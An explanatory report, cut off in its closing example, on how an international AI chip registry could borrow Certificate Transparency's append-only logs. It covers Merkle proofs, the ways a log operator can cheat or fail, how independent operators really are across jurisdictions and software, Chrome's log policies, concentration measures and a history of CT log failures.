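# Who should run the logs of an international AI chip registry: operator diversity and jurisdiction

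## What a chip registry log is and what its operator can do wrong

An AI chip registry would be a record of which AI chips exist, who holds them and where, updated at each transfer. AI chips are the specialised processors, mostly Nvidia's, that companies use in data centres to train and run large AI models. American lawmakers want better records of them because chips sold to one country sometimes end up in another. Researchers who work on possible AI treaties want rival states to be able to count each other's chips, because training a very large model takes a great many of them.

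Rival states that rely on the same registry cannot simply trust whoever keeps it. The web handles a similar problem with Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public append-only logs. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed document showing that the browser has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and sometimes issue one to the wrong party. They record what they issue in the CT logs, so that a domain's owner can find a certificate they never requested. An append-only log accepts new entries at the end but does not allow changes to old ones. Each log has a log operator, the organisation that runs it and holds its signing key, and CT has several operators.

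An international chip registry could copy this arrangement, with operators in different countries. No such registry existed in early December 2026, so CT is the nearest working model for its logs.

### Who has proposed a registry, and who would run it

Each entry would need at least the chip's identifier, maker, holder and location, and the transfer that brought it there. The identifier could be a serial number or, better, a public key whose matching private key is stored inside the chip, so that the chip can identify itself by signing a message. The operator of an append-only log adds new entries but never edits existing ones. When a data-centre firm sells a thousand chips, the operator records the sale in new entries, and each chip's current holder is listed in its latest entry.

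Registry proposals cover what to track in more detail than who would keep the record. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving governments the ability to halt very large training runs, and its plan includes a "Global Compute Supply Registry". The plan also includes a chain of custody for chips, identity checks on buyers and checks on a chip's location after the sale. The paper models the scheme as a whole on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which suggests an international agency with inspectors, but its outline of the registry doesn't specify who would run it.

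Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their work as an answer to how the United States and China would check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. They would first locate the chips, through declarations and physical inspections or by monitoring the factories that make them, and then track them with security cameras or a mechanism on the chip itself. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because such data centres may be hard to detect and partly because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. International inspectors would count the chips. In their summary, Scher and Thiergart leave open who would then hold the count and under whose law.

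A bill in the U.S. Congress names the Secretary of Commerce as the record-keeper. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would require exported AI chips to carry a mechanism for verifying their location, and would allow but not require the Secretary to record each chip's location and current end-user. The version that Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), keeps this power optional. It expands the group that the Secretary could require to supply the data from holders of export licences to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing a chip bound for another country. It does not direct the Secretary to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States.

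If Commerce did keep such a record, then, the record would have one operator, under one government, and would not have to list the chips on that government's soil. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that Congress should make the record compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. Rehman claims no legal experience and describes the post as lightly researched, but it is reasonable to think that a count begun now would be useful later. However, the other party to the treaty would have to take Commerce's word for the count unless Commerce had kept the record in a form that outsiders could check.

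The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose consent was needed to add it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. Eastland's sources described the changes to the text as minimal. Her article describes the act's duty to track the location or inventory of exported chips but does not mention the optional record.

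Nvidia has also announced its own record. Eastland reports that the company will require customers outside the United States that rent out computing power to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for audits by the American government. A government department and the main seller of the chips are now both plausible keepers of a large chip record, and the American government can give orders to both.

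Washington and Beijing have a dialogue on AI, but nobody has reported that it covers chip records. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Before the two presidents met again in November, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". After the meeting, the American Treasury Secretary announced an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for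 AI).

### How the log works

The log relies on hash functions, which turn any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The function that CT uses produces 32-byte hashes. Changing one digit of the data changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

The operator hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, then does the same with the results, until a single hash remains at the top, called the root. The structure is a Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. With eight entries it looks like this, where h3 is the hash of entry 3 and h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together:

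```
                    root
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
     / \       / \        / \       / \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The root depends on every entry. If anyone changes entry 3, h3 changes, and with it h34, h1234 and the root. The operator periodically signs a statement of the log's size and root. This statement, called the tree head, commits the operator to all eight entries.

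Suppose entry 3 records a purchase of chips, and the buyer wants to check that it is in the log. The buyer has the entry and the latest signed tree head, and needs only three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678, instead of the other seven entries. The buyer hashes entry 3 to get h3 and combines it with h4 to get h34. Combining h12 with h34 gives h1234, and combining that with h5678 gives a root. If this root matches the one in the tree head, entry 3 is in the log. An operator who had left the entry out would have to find three strings that lead to the right root, which would mean breaking the hash function.

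These three hashes are an inclusion proof. The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, so it grows slowly as the log gets larger. For a log with about 16.8 million entries, the proof is 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a later tree extends an earlier one, with nothing removed or altered. Suppose an inspector kept the tree head from when the log had six entries, and its root was the hash of h1234 and h56. When the log has eight entries, the operator sends the inspector h1234, h56 and h78. The inspector checks that h1234 and h56 hash to the old root. The inspector then hashes h56 and h78 to get h5678, and checks that h1234 and h5678 hash to the new root. Because both roots are computed from the same h1234 and h56, the first six entries must be the same in both trees. If the operator had changed entry 2 in the meantime, no three hashes would pass both checks.

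A log needs time to build the tree and sign a new head, but a seller with a shipment waiting may want an answer at once. CT logs handle this by issuing a receipt, a signed promise to include an entry, which CT calls a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The log then customarily has 24 hours to include the entry. The website sends the receipt along with its certificate, and browsers that enforce CT require receipts from more than one operator. In a chip registry, a customs office or the next buyer might check the receipts.

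These calculations are useful only if someone does them. A monitor downloads a log's entries, checks them against the tree heads and looks for false entries. A witness countersigns a tree head after checking that it extends the last one the witness saw.

Chips change hands, which creates a problem that certificates mostly do not have. An inclusion proof for a sale in March stays valid after the buyer has resold the chips in June, so a dishonest holder could use the March entry to sell the same chips twice. The next buyer needs to know that no later entry exists, which an inclusion proof cannot show. A monitor with a full copy of the log can check for later entries. Another possibility is a second tree, arranged by chip identifier, in which each chip has exactly one place, holding its latest entry. With several operators, the June sale may be in another operator's log, so the buyer or the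 monitor would have to check every log.

### What the operator can still do

An operator can give a receipt for an entry and then never add the entry to the log. Customs officers who look only at receipts would let the chips through, and no monitor would ever see the shipment. Anyone who holds the receipt can ask for an inclusion proof after the deadline. If none comes, the receipt, a later tree head and the full list of entries behind that tree head together prove the omission. The operator cannot disown the receipt or the tree head, because it signed both. But if the seller, the buyer and the operator are all content with the omission, the customs office or another party that kept the receipt has to request the proof.

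In a split view, the operator shows different parties different versions of the log, each internally consistent. In the eight-entry log, foreign inspectors might see entry 8 as a routine sale to a university, while the operator's own government sees an entry 8 that puts the same chips in a military laboratory. Inclusion proofs verify within each version. The operator must then keep the two groups from ever comparing versions, because no later tree can be consistent with both. Two signed tree heads of the same size with different roots are enough to prove the deception, but it is hard for one party to obtain both, which is the reason for having witnesses.

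An operator can also refuse or delay an entry. This is much harder to prove, since the operator has signed nothing. If the submitter complains, the operator can blame a server fault. If customs will not release chips without a receipt, an operator that refuses entries from one country's buyers in effect embargoes them. The obvious remedy is a second operator that will accept the entry, as long as the two answer to different governments.

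Disclosure is not a risk in CT, because everything in the logs is public. A full chip registry, however, would show where each company and perhaps each army keeps its computing power. The American drafters saw some of this danger. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives directs the Secretary of Commerce to give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when devising the later, enhanced chip mechanisms. An operator that copies confidential entries and hands them to its government leaves no trace in the tree. Adding a second operator increases this risk, because entries can leak from any operator that holds them in full.

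A log could hold only hashes of the entries, with the entries themselves open to authorised inspectors. Because there are few chip buyers and data centres, an outsider could identify an entry from a plain hash by hashing likely entries until one matched. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this. A monitor without access to the entries could then no longer look for false ones, though it could still check that the log only grows.

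Finally, an operator can stop running its log because it runs out of money, is ordered to stop or loses interest. Anyone who has both a copy of the entries and the last tree head can still check the entries against it. But no new transfers can be added to that log, and transfers for which the operator had issued receipts but not yet added entries may never be recorded there.

The operator cannot alter old entries unnoticed if others hold earlier tree heads. But if the only people who kept those tree heads work for the same government as the operator, they and the operator can together change old entries and present the new version to everyone else as the original. Anyone who steals or seizes the signing key can also issue receipts and tree heads in the operator's name.

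Even if the operator does none of this, the log may contain many false entries, because it proves only what someone entered, not that the entry is true of a physical chip. If the rules require both seller and buyer to sign each entry, the operator cannot invent a sale between them, but the two can still agree to record a false sale or leave out a real one. Asianet Newsable reports that in November 2025 American prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals with smuggling chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. A registry could have an accurate entry for the shipment to Thailand or Malaysia but would have none for the shipment on to China.

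Checks on the chips themselves can narrow this gap. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places, since the delay indicates its distance from each server. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts the private key the chip uses to sign its answers can make it appear to be somewhere else. Inspectors can also count chips in person, but the American bill provides only for "periodic" audits, and even those are one option among several. Rehman objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, since a firm that knows the date can move whatever it wants to hide beforehand.

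## When two operators count as independent

Two operators are independent when no common cause could make them fail or lie together. They are not independent if, for example, one court could order both to refuse a Chinese buyer's entries.

Two operators can be much more likely to fail together if they share a cause of failure. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or one in 10,000. If instead half of each operator's risk comes from the failure of a cloud company from which both rent servers, the chance of losing both is about one in 200. That is fifty times higher, even though each operator is as reliable as before.

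Whether two operators are independent depends on what might cause them to fail. A Swiss and a Chinese operator that run the same program are independent if the worry is a Swiss court order, but not if it is a bug in the program. The reverse is true of two Swiss operators that run different programs.

### What two operators can share

A parent company can instruct every operator it owns, and a government can give orders to every operator with its legal seat in the country. The servers may be in another country, where the local police can seize them without the owner's consent.

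Geomys, a firm that maintains open-source software, operates a CT log called Tuscolo. According to *The Tuscolo Static CT log*, by the firm's founder (Valsorda, 2025), the log runs on a single server, which the company Port 179 hosts in a London building belonging to Digital Realty, an American company. British police could therefore seize the server, an American court could put pressure on Digital Realty, and the country where Geomys has its legal seat could give orders to Geomys.

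People outside an operator's staff may also be able to use its signing key. Geomys's published configuration shows that the Tuscolo log's signing keys come from secret files on the server. Port 179's owner, benjojo, says he and Geomys run the log together, although the announcement names only Geomys as the operator. If Port 179 also helped run a second operator's server in this way, one person might be able to sign for both operators.

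IPng Networks, a small Swiss network company, keeps its keys on an encrypted part of the disk, which protects them if anyone transports the machine, according to its *Certificate Transparency* (2025). Encryption would not keep out somebody who controls the machine while it is running. IPng's two production logs run on separate machines in the same NTT data centre near Zurich. Two operators that rented space there, or that used the same cloud company, could go down in the same power cut.

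A witness also needs to run on a different machine from the log it checks. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a test witness that runs on the same machine as the Tuscolo logs. This is harmless in a test, but in a working registry, anyone who took over the shared machine could produce both a false tree head and the countersignature meant to guard against it.

Operators in different countries may still run the same software. One of IPng's production logs runs TesseraCT, a program written at Google. *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) reports that a bug in TesseraCT put incorrect data into one of IPng's logs. *Maintenance on IPng's Halloumi and Lipase logs* (van Pelt, 2025) describes another fault, found in December 2025, that affected every version of the program regardless of the storage it used. Google's team wrote the fix for that fault. A log in Switzerland thus depended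 on programmers at an American company, even though IPng owned the hardware and held the keys.

An operator can avoid this by writing its own program, as Cloudflare did for its newest logs. In *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, Valenta (2025) traced missing data in those logs to a recent change in Cloudflare's own code. Such a bug affects only one operator, but that operator has to find and fix it alone.

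Operators may also copy each other's admission rules. A CT log accepts only certificates that lead back to an authority on its list. The TesseraCT log software has no built-in way to fetch the standard list, so IPng's engineer copied the one from Geomys's log, Tuscolo. His copy had 248 of Tuscolo's 249 root certificates, and he suggested updating it daily. If Geomys then dropped an authority, by mistake or under orders, IPng could drop it too within a day. The equivalent in a chip registry would be a list of the makers and dealers whose entries an operator accepts.

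Money and customers can tie operators together in less obvious ways. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority that also runs logs, sponsored the development of Sunlight, the program behind Tuscolo, according to Valsorda's *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*. When Tuscolo opened, it was receiving every certificate that Let's Encrypt issued. But Geomys pays for the log itself, about $10,350 a year, so if Let's Encrypt closed, Tuscolo would lose a large source of new entries and keep its funding.

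In a chip registry, customers would probably be the hardest layer to separate. If operators charged a fee for each entry, every operator might get most of its income from Nvidia and its buyers, whichever country it was in.

### How Chrome tests for independence

A browser needs a much simpler test that a program can apply instantly. Until April 2022, Chrome required a receipt from one of Google's own logs. *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2020) describes the rule as one Google log plus one log from another operator. From 2015 the rule covered only the most strictly checked class of certificates, and from 2018 it covered all newly issued ones.

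Google had made its own logs compulsory because it wanted stability while nobody yet knew how CT would work across the whole web. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien 2022) explains that by 2022 logs had become more reliable, Chrome had begun to check that logs kept the promises in their receipts, and Google could respond quickly when a log changed. For certificates issued from 15 April 2022, Chrome has accepted receipts from any two distinct operators on its list.

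Under the old rule, nobody could get Chrome to accept a certificate while keeping it out of the logs unless Google took part or lost control of a key. Now any two operators can make this possible by taking part or losing control of their keys. But the change also means that no single operator can hold up every new certificate meant for Chrome, as a failure of all Google's logs once could have. If a chip registry required the same operator's receipt on every entry, that operator's government would be able to block sales.

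O'Brien gives two reasons for still requiring two operators. Something may go wrong across all of one operator's logs, or an operator may decide to stop running logs altogether. Both reasons concern the failure of one operator, and he does not mention two operators colluding to lie. He also says nothing about who owns the operators or which countries they are in.

Under Chrome's current policy, two operators are distinct if they have separate entries in the operators section of log_list.json, Google's list of the logs that Chrome accepts. Who owns an operator, where its servers are and who can use its keys don't affect whether it counts as distinct. A certificate valid for more than 180 days needs receipts from three different logs, but two of the three may belong to the same operator.

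When a log changes operators, Chrome's log list can record the previous operator and the date of the handover. Chrome then attributes each receipt to whoever ran the log at the time stamped on it. Otherwise, a sale could invalidate certificates that were valid when the authority issued them. But the log writes the time stamp itself. A dishonest buyer with the log's old key could sign a receipt, date it before the sale and combine it with a receipt from a log the buyer already ran, and Chrome would count the buyer as two operators.

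Google has sometimes considered which software logs run. Older logs answer each query individually, while newer "static" logs publish their contents as plain files. When Chrome first accepted static logs, it still required at least one receipt from an older-style log. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, explains that the new programs had been tested little and several might have failed at once. By November 2025, Chrome had accepted static logs from three operators, who used two programs between them, and DeBlasio proposed dropping the requirement. Chrome's policy no longer includes it, though Apple still had a similar rule in April 2026.

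### The operators browsers recognise

Treitz (2026, *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*) counts seven trusted operators for Chrome and Firefox and eight for Safari, but does not name them. Chrome and Firefox have the same count because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, recognises the logs on Chrome's list (Wilson 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*). A list of logs for certificates expiring in 2027, in a thread begun by DeBlasio (2025, *Call for 2027 Log Shards*), includes logs from eight operators that Chrome had accepted or would soon accept. Treitz may have counted at a different date.

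The table shows those eight. The source for the American seats is Korzhitskii and Carlsson, who described the five operators at the time as based in the United States, though a company based in one country can be registered in another. A dash means "unconfirmed".

| Operator | Legal seat | Owner | Hosting | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | United States | Alphabet | – | – (older type of log) |
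| Cloudflare | United States | Shareholders; listed company | – | Based on Google's Trillian in 2019; its own Azul for newer logs that Chrome has not accepted |
| DigiCert | United States | – | – | – (older type of log) |
| Sectigo | United States | – | – | – (older type of log) |
| Let's Encrypt | United States | Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit | – | Sunlight |
| TrustAsia | China; its log page gives no address | – | – | – (both types of log) |
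| Geomys | – | Valsorda's firm | Port 179's server in London | Sunlight |
| IPng Networks | Switzerland | – | Its engineers' own servers near Zurich | Sunlight and TesseraCT |

The two smallest operators have published the most about their hosting. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* names the program and includes a request for donations, but does not say where the servers are. TrustAsia promises long-term service on its log page without naming its program or its data centres. A chip registry could require prospective operators to disclose these details, because nobody can rule out a common cause without knowing what each operator depends on.

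The list of operators is more varied than it was. Korzhitskii and Carlsson found that in 2019 Google and Apple relied on only the first five operators in the table. China's internet registry, CNNIC, had run a log, but Google and Apple had stopped recognizing it. The list now has three more operators, including one from China and one from Switzerland.

The operators vary less in the software they use. Let's Encrypt, Geomys and IPng all run Sunlight, and IPng also runs TesseraCT, which comes from Google. In March 2026 Suvorov (2026), in *Static CT Logs*, was looking for a recognised static log that used anything else. Luke Valenta of Cloudflare replied that Cloudflare's logs were still suitable for testing, but that Chrome's team had marked them "rejected" for the time being because they were sometimes unavailable. An operator in a third country would add less independence than the table suggests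 if it also ran Sunlight or TesseraCT.

### Which operators certificate authorities use

Eight recognised operators do not give a certificate authority eight equal choices in practice. Valsorda (2026), in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, counted which logs had signed the receipts in each day's new certificates. Among the large authorities, only Let's Encrypt seemed to spread its certificates evenly over the available logs. The others mostly used Google, DigiCert and Sectigo:

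- Sectigo used one of Google's logs and one of its own.
- DigiCert used Google's logs and its own.
- GoDaddy used logs of Google, DigiCert and Cloudflare.
- Google's own certificate authority used a mix of logs of the older type.

Valsorda runs one of the logs that most authorities neglect, so he has an interest in the matter. He also had Claude Opus 4.6 build the whole dashboard and had not read the code. But Sectigo and Google replied in the same thread, and neither disputed what he said about them.

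Sectigo, DigiCert and GoDaddy therefore got most or all of their receipts from operators based in the United States. Chrome accepts a certificate whose two receipts both come from US operators, because its list has a separate entry for each operator. A US order that applied to every operator in the country could affect both receipts.

Sectigo and DigiCert, which CT is meant to check, also sign one of the receipts for their own certificates, so Google is the only outside party whose receipt such a certificate needs. Chrome's policy does not forbid this, and Valsorda's own data show that it happens, although his article urging people to run logs says that authorities must use logs run by third parties. If a chip maker could run a log and choose it for its own sales, a registry with a two-operator rule would likewise have only one outsider checking each of those sales.

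The replies suggest that habit explains much of this. Four years after the one-Google-log rule ended, Google's certificate authority said its submission software still needed updating to reflect that change, among other things. Rob Stradling of Sectigo said his company had always used a fixed, manually set list of logs and typically changed it only when a log was down or performing poorly. He was building a program to choose among all available logs. Chrome's new rule had allowed certificate authorities to use a wider range of operators, but most had little reason to change a setup that worked.

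On 27 March 2026, Let's Encrypt began to prefer static logs. Valsorda singles out Let's Encrypt itself, Geomys and IPng as operators in the new pattern. The change spread Let's Encrypt's certificates more widely, towards logs in Britain and Switzerland, but it also concentrated them among operators that all run the same log software, Sunlight.

The imbalance already existed in 2018, when Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues found in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* that five certificate authorities had issued 99 per cent of the certificates logged that April and sent them to only a few logs. Let's Encrypt relied on Google's logs and on Cloudflare's Nimbus, which then had trouble with the load. In 2019, Korzhitskii and Carlsson found that some authorities appeared on the acceptance lists of only one or two operators, so they had much less choice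 than the number of recognised operators suggested. The same could happen to chip buyers if some operators would not take entries from their country.

### Measuring concentration

The effective number of operators accounts for how unevenly entries are divided among them. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each operator's share of the entries. That sum is the chance that two entries picked at random come from the same operator. Four operators with equal shares have an effective number of 4. If one operator has nearly all the entries, the effective number is just above 1, however many small operators share the rest.

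Take a registry with five operators and invented shares of 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 per cent. Suppose the first four are in the same country. Adding up shares by country instead of by operator then gives the effective number of jurisdictions:

```
operators:      0.40² + 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.26     1 / 0.26 = 3.8
jurisdictions:  0.90² + 0.10²                         = 0.82     1 / 0.82 = 1.2
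```

The registry has 3.8 effective operators but only 1.2 effective jurisdictions. The same calculation works for any other layer, such as software. If the first, third and fifth operators run the same program and the other two each run their own, there are 1.9 effective programs. Keeping these results separate is better than averaging them, because software diversity does not protect the logs against a court order.

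Requiring two receipts does not remove the problem. Suppose each entry needs receipts from two different operators, and the invented shares are now shares of all receipts. The fifth operator, the only one abroad, signs 10 per cent of the receipts, so its receipt is on 20 per cent of the entries, because each entry has two. The other 80 per cent have both receipts from the same country, and a rule like Chrome's would accept them all. The 80 per cent figure is probably more useful than the effective number to a government deciding whether to trust the registry, because it shows how many entries a rival could control completely.

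Scheitle and colleagues recorded which logs had signed the receipts inside certificates in web traffic from the University of California at Berkeley between April 2017 and May 2018. Google's logs had signed 58 per cent of these receipts, Symantec's 22 per cent, DigiCert's 14 per cent and Venafi's 6 per cent, with hardly any left for the rest. Applying the calculation to these shares gives 2.5 effective operators. But DigiCert bought Symantec's certificate business in October 2017, about halfway through the period, and counting the two as one owner lowers the number to 2.1.

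The result also depends heavily on what one counts. When Scheitle and colleagues scanned the web's servers in May 2018, 74 per cent of the certificates that contained receipts had one from Cloudflare's Nimbus2018 log. In the Berkeley traffic, the same log had signed 0.05 per cent of the receipts. Part of the gap arose because Chrome had only accepted the log that March, but the researchers attributed it mainly to a few very popular sites that account for much of what people visit. A chip registry would also have to choose whether to count entries, chips or computing power. An operator with a tenth of the entries could hold the records of most of the world's AI chips if its few customers were the largest data-centre companies.

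## How Certificate Transparency logs have failed and been retired

In March 2017 Chrome stopped recognizing a CT log run by Venafi, a security company, because the log had published contradictory tree heads. Venafi chose to shut down its next log. *Announcing sunset of Venafi CT log server* (Nair, 2018) explained that Venafi had started logging to speed up the adoption of CT and no longer saw a need for its own log, since all certificates were now going into CT.

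Logs also close on schedule. Operators divide their logs into shards that each accept only certificates expiring within a fixed period, such as the second half of 2025. After that period, every certificate in the shard has expired and browsers no longer need its receipts, so the operator can shut the shard down.

A fault, a withdrawal and a scheduled closure affect receipts differently. Chrome's list gives each log a state, which determines what its receipts are worth:

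- Usable: the log takes new entries and its receipts count in full. A newly accepted log is first "Qualified", which has the same effect in an up-to-date browser.
- ReadOnly: the log takes no new entries, but its receipts still count in full.
- Retired: receipts dated before a cut-off count towards the number a certificate needs, but the certificate must also have a receipt from a log that Chrome still accepts.
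- Rejected: the log's receipts count for nothing.

Chrome moves a faulty log to the Retired state, and moves a shard to Rejected once its period has ended. If an operator leaves early, some certificates in its logs are still in use, so Chrome has to keep those logs in ReadOnly or Retired until the certificates expire.

### Five faults

Izenpe, a Spanish certificate authority, used one signing key for both its public log and a test log. Edgecombe (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, showed that a certificate submitted to the test log got a receipt that Chrome would accept as coming from the public log. More than 24 hours later, the certificate was still missing from the public log, so anyone watching only that log would have missed it. Izenpe shut down the test log, admitted the mistake and said that only one real certificate was affected. But the same key had signed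 two different trees, and Izenpe could no longer prove that its public log was append-only. Sleevi (2016), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, announced that Chrome would stop recognising the log on 30 May.

Venafi's fault began with an outage of Amazon's storage service on 28 February 2017. Venafi's last good backup dated from 17:36 GMT. At 18:42 the log published a tree head covering 90,167 entries, and soon afterwards Amazon's system shut the server down. The replacement server loaded the old backup and at 22:23 published a tree head covering only 90,161 entries, some of them in different positions. Venafi stopped it about two minutes later, but nine monitors had already fetched the false tree head. Ayer (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, reported the same day that no valid consistency proof connected it to the log's next one. ("STH" is short for signed tree head.)

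Ben Laurie of Google argued in the same thread that Chrome should keep the log. He said the corrected log seemed to contain every certificate, so nobody had lost anything, and monitoring software could ignore the one bad tree head. Ayer replied that a monitor that had accepted the false tree head would now reject every new entry. He also pointed out that a dishonest operator caught showing two versions of the log could blame a technical problem too. Ayer's argument seems stronger for a registry shared by rival states, because if inspectors accept an outage as an excuse once, operators will use that excuse many more times.

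The log failed again during this discussion. On 13 March it restarted with an empty database and published a tree head covering no entries. The next day, Sleevi (2017) gave notice in *Upcoming Log Removal* that recognition of the log would end on 28 March.

In May 2020, DigiCert reported in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (Rowley, 2020) that intruders had entered the servers of its CT2 log through a flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers. The Salt controller was open to the internet because the hosting company had no private network when DigiCert set up the log. The intruders could have requested the signing key. Rowley doubted that they had done so, since they were openly running other services on the machines, but he had no proof and recommended assuming that they had the key. Chrome retired the log on 19 May.

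A single wrong bit ended DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor calculated a root from the log's entries and raised an alarm because it did not match the root the log had signed. Google's monitoring also caught the problem. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) traces it to entry 65,562,066. The entry was correct, but one bit of its hash had flipped before DigiCert built it into the tree, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

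DigiCert could not correct the hash because it had already signed a tree head that depended on the wrong one. It also could not find an entry that produced the wrong hash without breaking the hash function. In an earlier, milder fault, Cloudflare's Nimbus 2018 log had a correct tree but served entries that did not match it. Andrew Ayer noted on the CT mailing list that Cloudflare could fix this by serving the right entries. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) set the cut-off at 21 July and stressed that nothing suggested DigiCert was to blame.

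Yeti 2025 failed after months of warnings. DigiCert reported that the log held 1.25 billion entries, although the company had tested the software only up to a billion (Blevins, 2025, *DigiCert working to address log issues*). Its sister log, Nessie 2025, had just failed at 880 million. Monitors were also struggling to read Yeti 2025. Bas Westerbaan wrote that his monitor was about 100 million entries behind because it could download only 70 entries a second and needed about 120 to keep up (*Problems monitoring Yeti2025*, 2025). In July, Ibarra Lopez announced that the log had "encountered unrecoverable errors" and that its receipts dated after 24 July would not count (2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*).

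### Whether a second operator would have helped

An entry recorded in two logs survives the loss of one, unless the same fault affects both. In some of these cases, a second log run by the same operator would have been enough to preserve the entries.

| Log | Fault | Would another log of the same operator have helped? | Would another operator's log have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izenpe (2016) | Key shared with a test log | Yes, if it had its own key | Yes |
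| Venafi (2017) | Old backup loaded after a cloud outage | Only if it stored its backups elsewhere | Only if it stored its backups elsewhere |
| DigiCert CT2 (2020) | Signing key exposed | Yes; DigiCert ran its other logs separately | Yes |
| Yeti 2022 (2021) | One flipped bit | Yes | Yes |
| Yeti 2025 (2025) | Unrecoverable errors | Doubtful | Yes, if it had spare capacity |

The doubt about Yeti 2025 arises because three other DigiCert shards failed together in spring 2025. Nessie 2025 ran on DigiCert's own code and a Cassandra database. It shared almost no software with the other two, Wyvern 2025h1 and Sphinx 2025h1, which ran on Google's Trillian and a MariaDB database. But DigiCert had sized all three from the previous year's traffic, and new entries were arriving at two to two and a half times the old rate. The same team monitored all three. According to the company's review, that team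 did not know the CT code, so it left alarms unanswered. Google had to tell DigiCert that entries were missing their deadlines. Logs that run different software can therefore still fail together if they share staff and capacity planning.

DigiCert could not quickly replace what it had lost. Joe DeBlasio of Chrome's CT team wrote in the same thread that monitoring and rolling out a new shard takes around 100 days. He wanted to keep Yeti 2025 running until July because retiring it immediately would have left DigiCert without a log for certificates expiring in the first half of the year. A second operator can help in such an emergency only if browsers already recognise it and it has capacity for the extra entries.

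A second American operator with separate machines, storage and staff would have protected against these five faults as well as a Swiss or Chinese one. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log. He attributed six to logs that issued receipts faster than they added entries to the tree, and six to unsuitable databases. Four more had unknown causes, probably also the gap between receipts and entries. The rest came from configuration mistakes, cosmic rays, manual administration, a lack of resources and one break-in. No government order appears on his list. The failures of CT logs are good evidence for having several operators, but they provide almost no evidence about whether those operators should be in different countries.

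The most common fault that led to a log's removal was issuing a receipt for an entry and never adding that entry to the tree. In January 2018 Chrome announced that it would remove two logs for this. StartCom's log had left out numerous entries, and StartCom seemed to have added some of them again months later without telling anyone, according to O'Brien (2018), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*. WoSign's log had issued at least 18 such receipts, and O'Brien (2018) complained in a second notice, also titled *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, that WoSign's answers were too vague to establish the extent of the problem. The logs ran under separate names, but Certificate Transparency's *Our Story* treats StartCom and WoSign as one Chinese certificate authority, so receipts from both logs would have given little more protection than a receipt from one.

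Ayer proposes that a log issue a receipt only after it has added the entry and signed and stored a new tree head. A chip registry could easily do this, since a shipment of chips can presumably wait a few seconds or minutes for a receipt. Ayer estimates that delaying receipts in this way, along with simpler storage and software that guards against configuration mistakes, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

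Extra operators do not find faults either. A few outsiders found several of the worst ones. Ayer reported Venafi's false tree head and was among those who caught the Yeti 2022 error. DeBlasio also credits him with finding the missing data in Cloudflare's Raio log in July 2025. Valenta then withdrew the application to have the Raio shards recognised. Edgecombe's monitor no longer runs. In January 2026 Kurt Roeckx, who had helped reconstruct the Venafi incident, wrote that he would probably stop following the 2025 logs for lack of resources.

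### Why websites kept working

By Ayer's count, seven logs had failed before Yeti 2022, and none had affected people browsing the web. Chrome requires at least one of the receipts inside a certificate to come from a log that it accepts at the time of checking. The certificate must also have enough receipts in total, but the others may come from logs that Chrome has since retired.

A hypothetical certificate is issued on 1 June 2025 and is valid for 90 days, until 30 August. It needs two receipts and has one from Yeti 2025 and one from a Google log.

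1. On 1 July Chrome accepts both logs, so the certificate passes.
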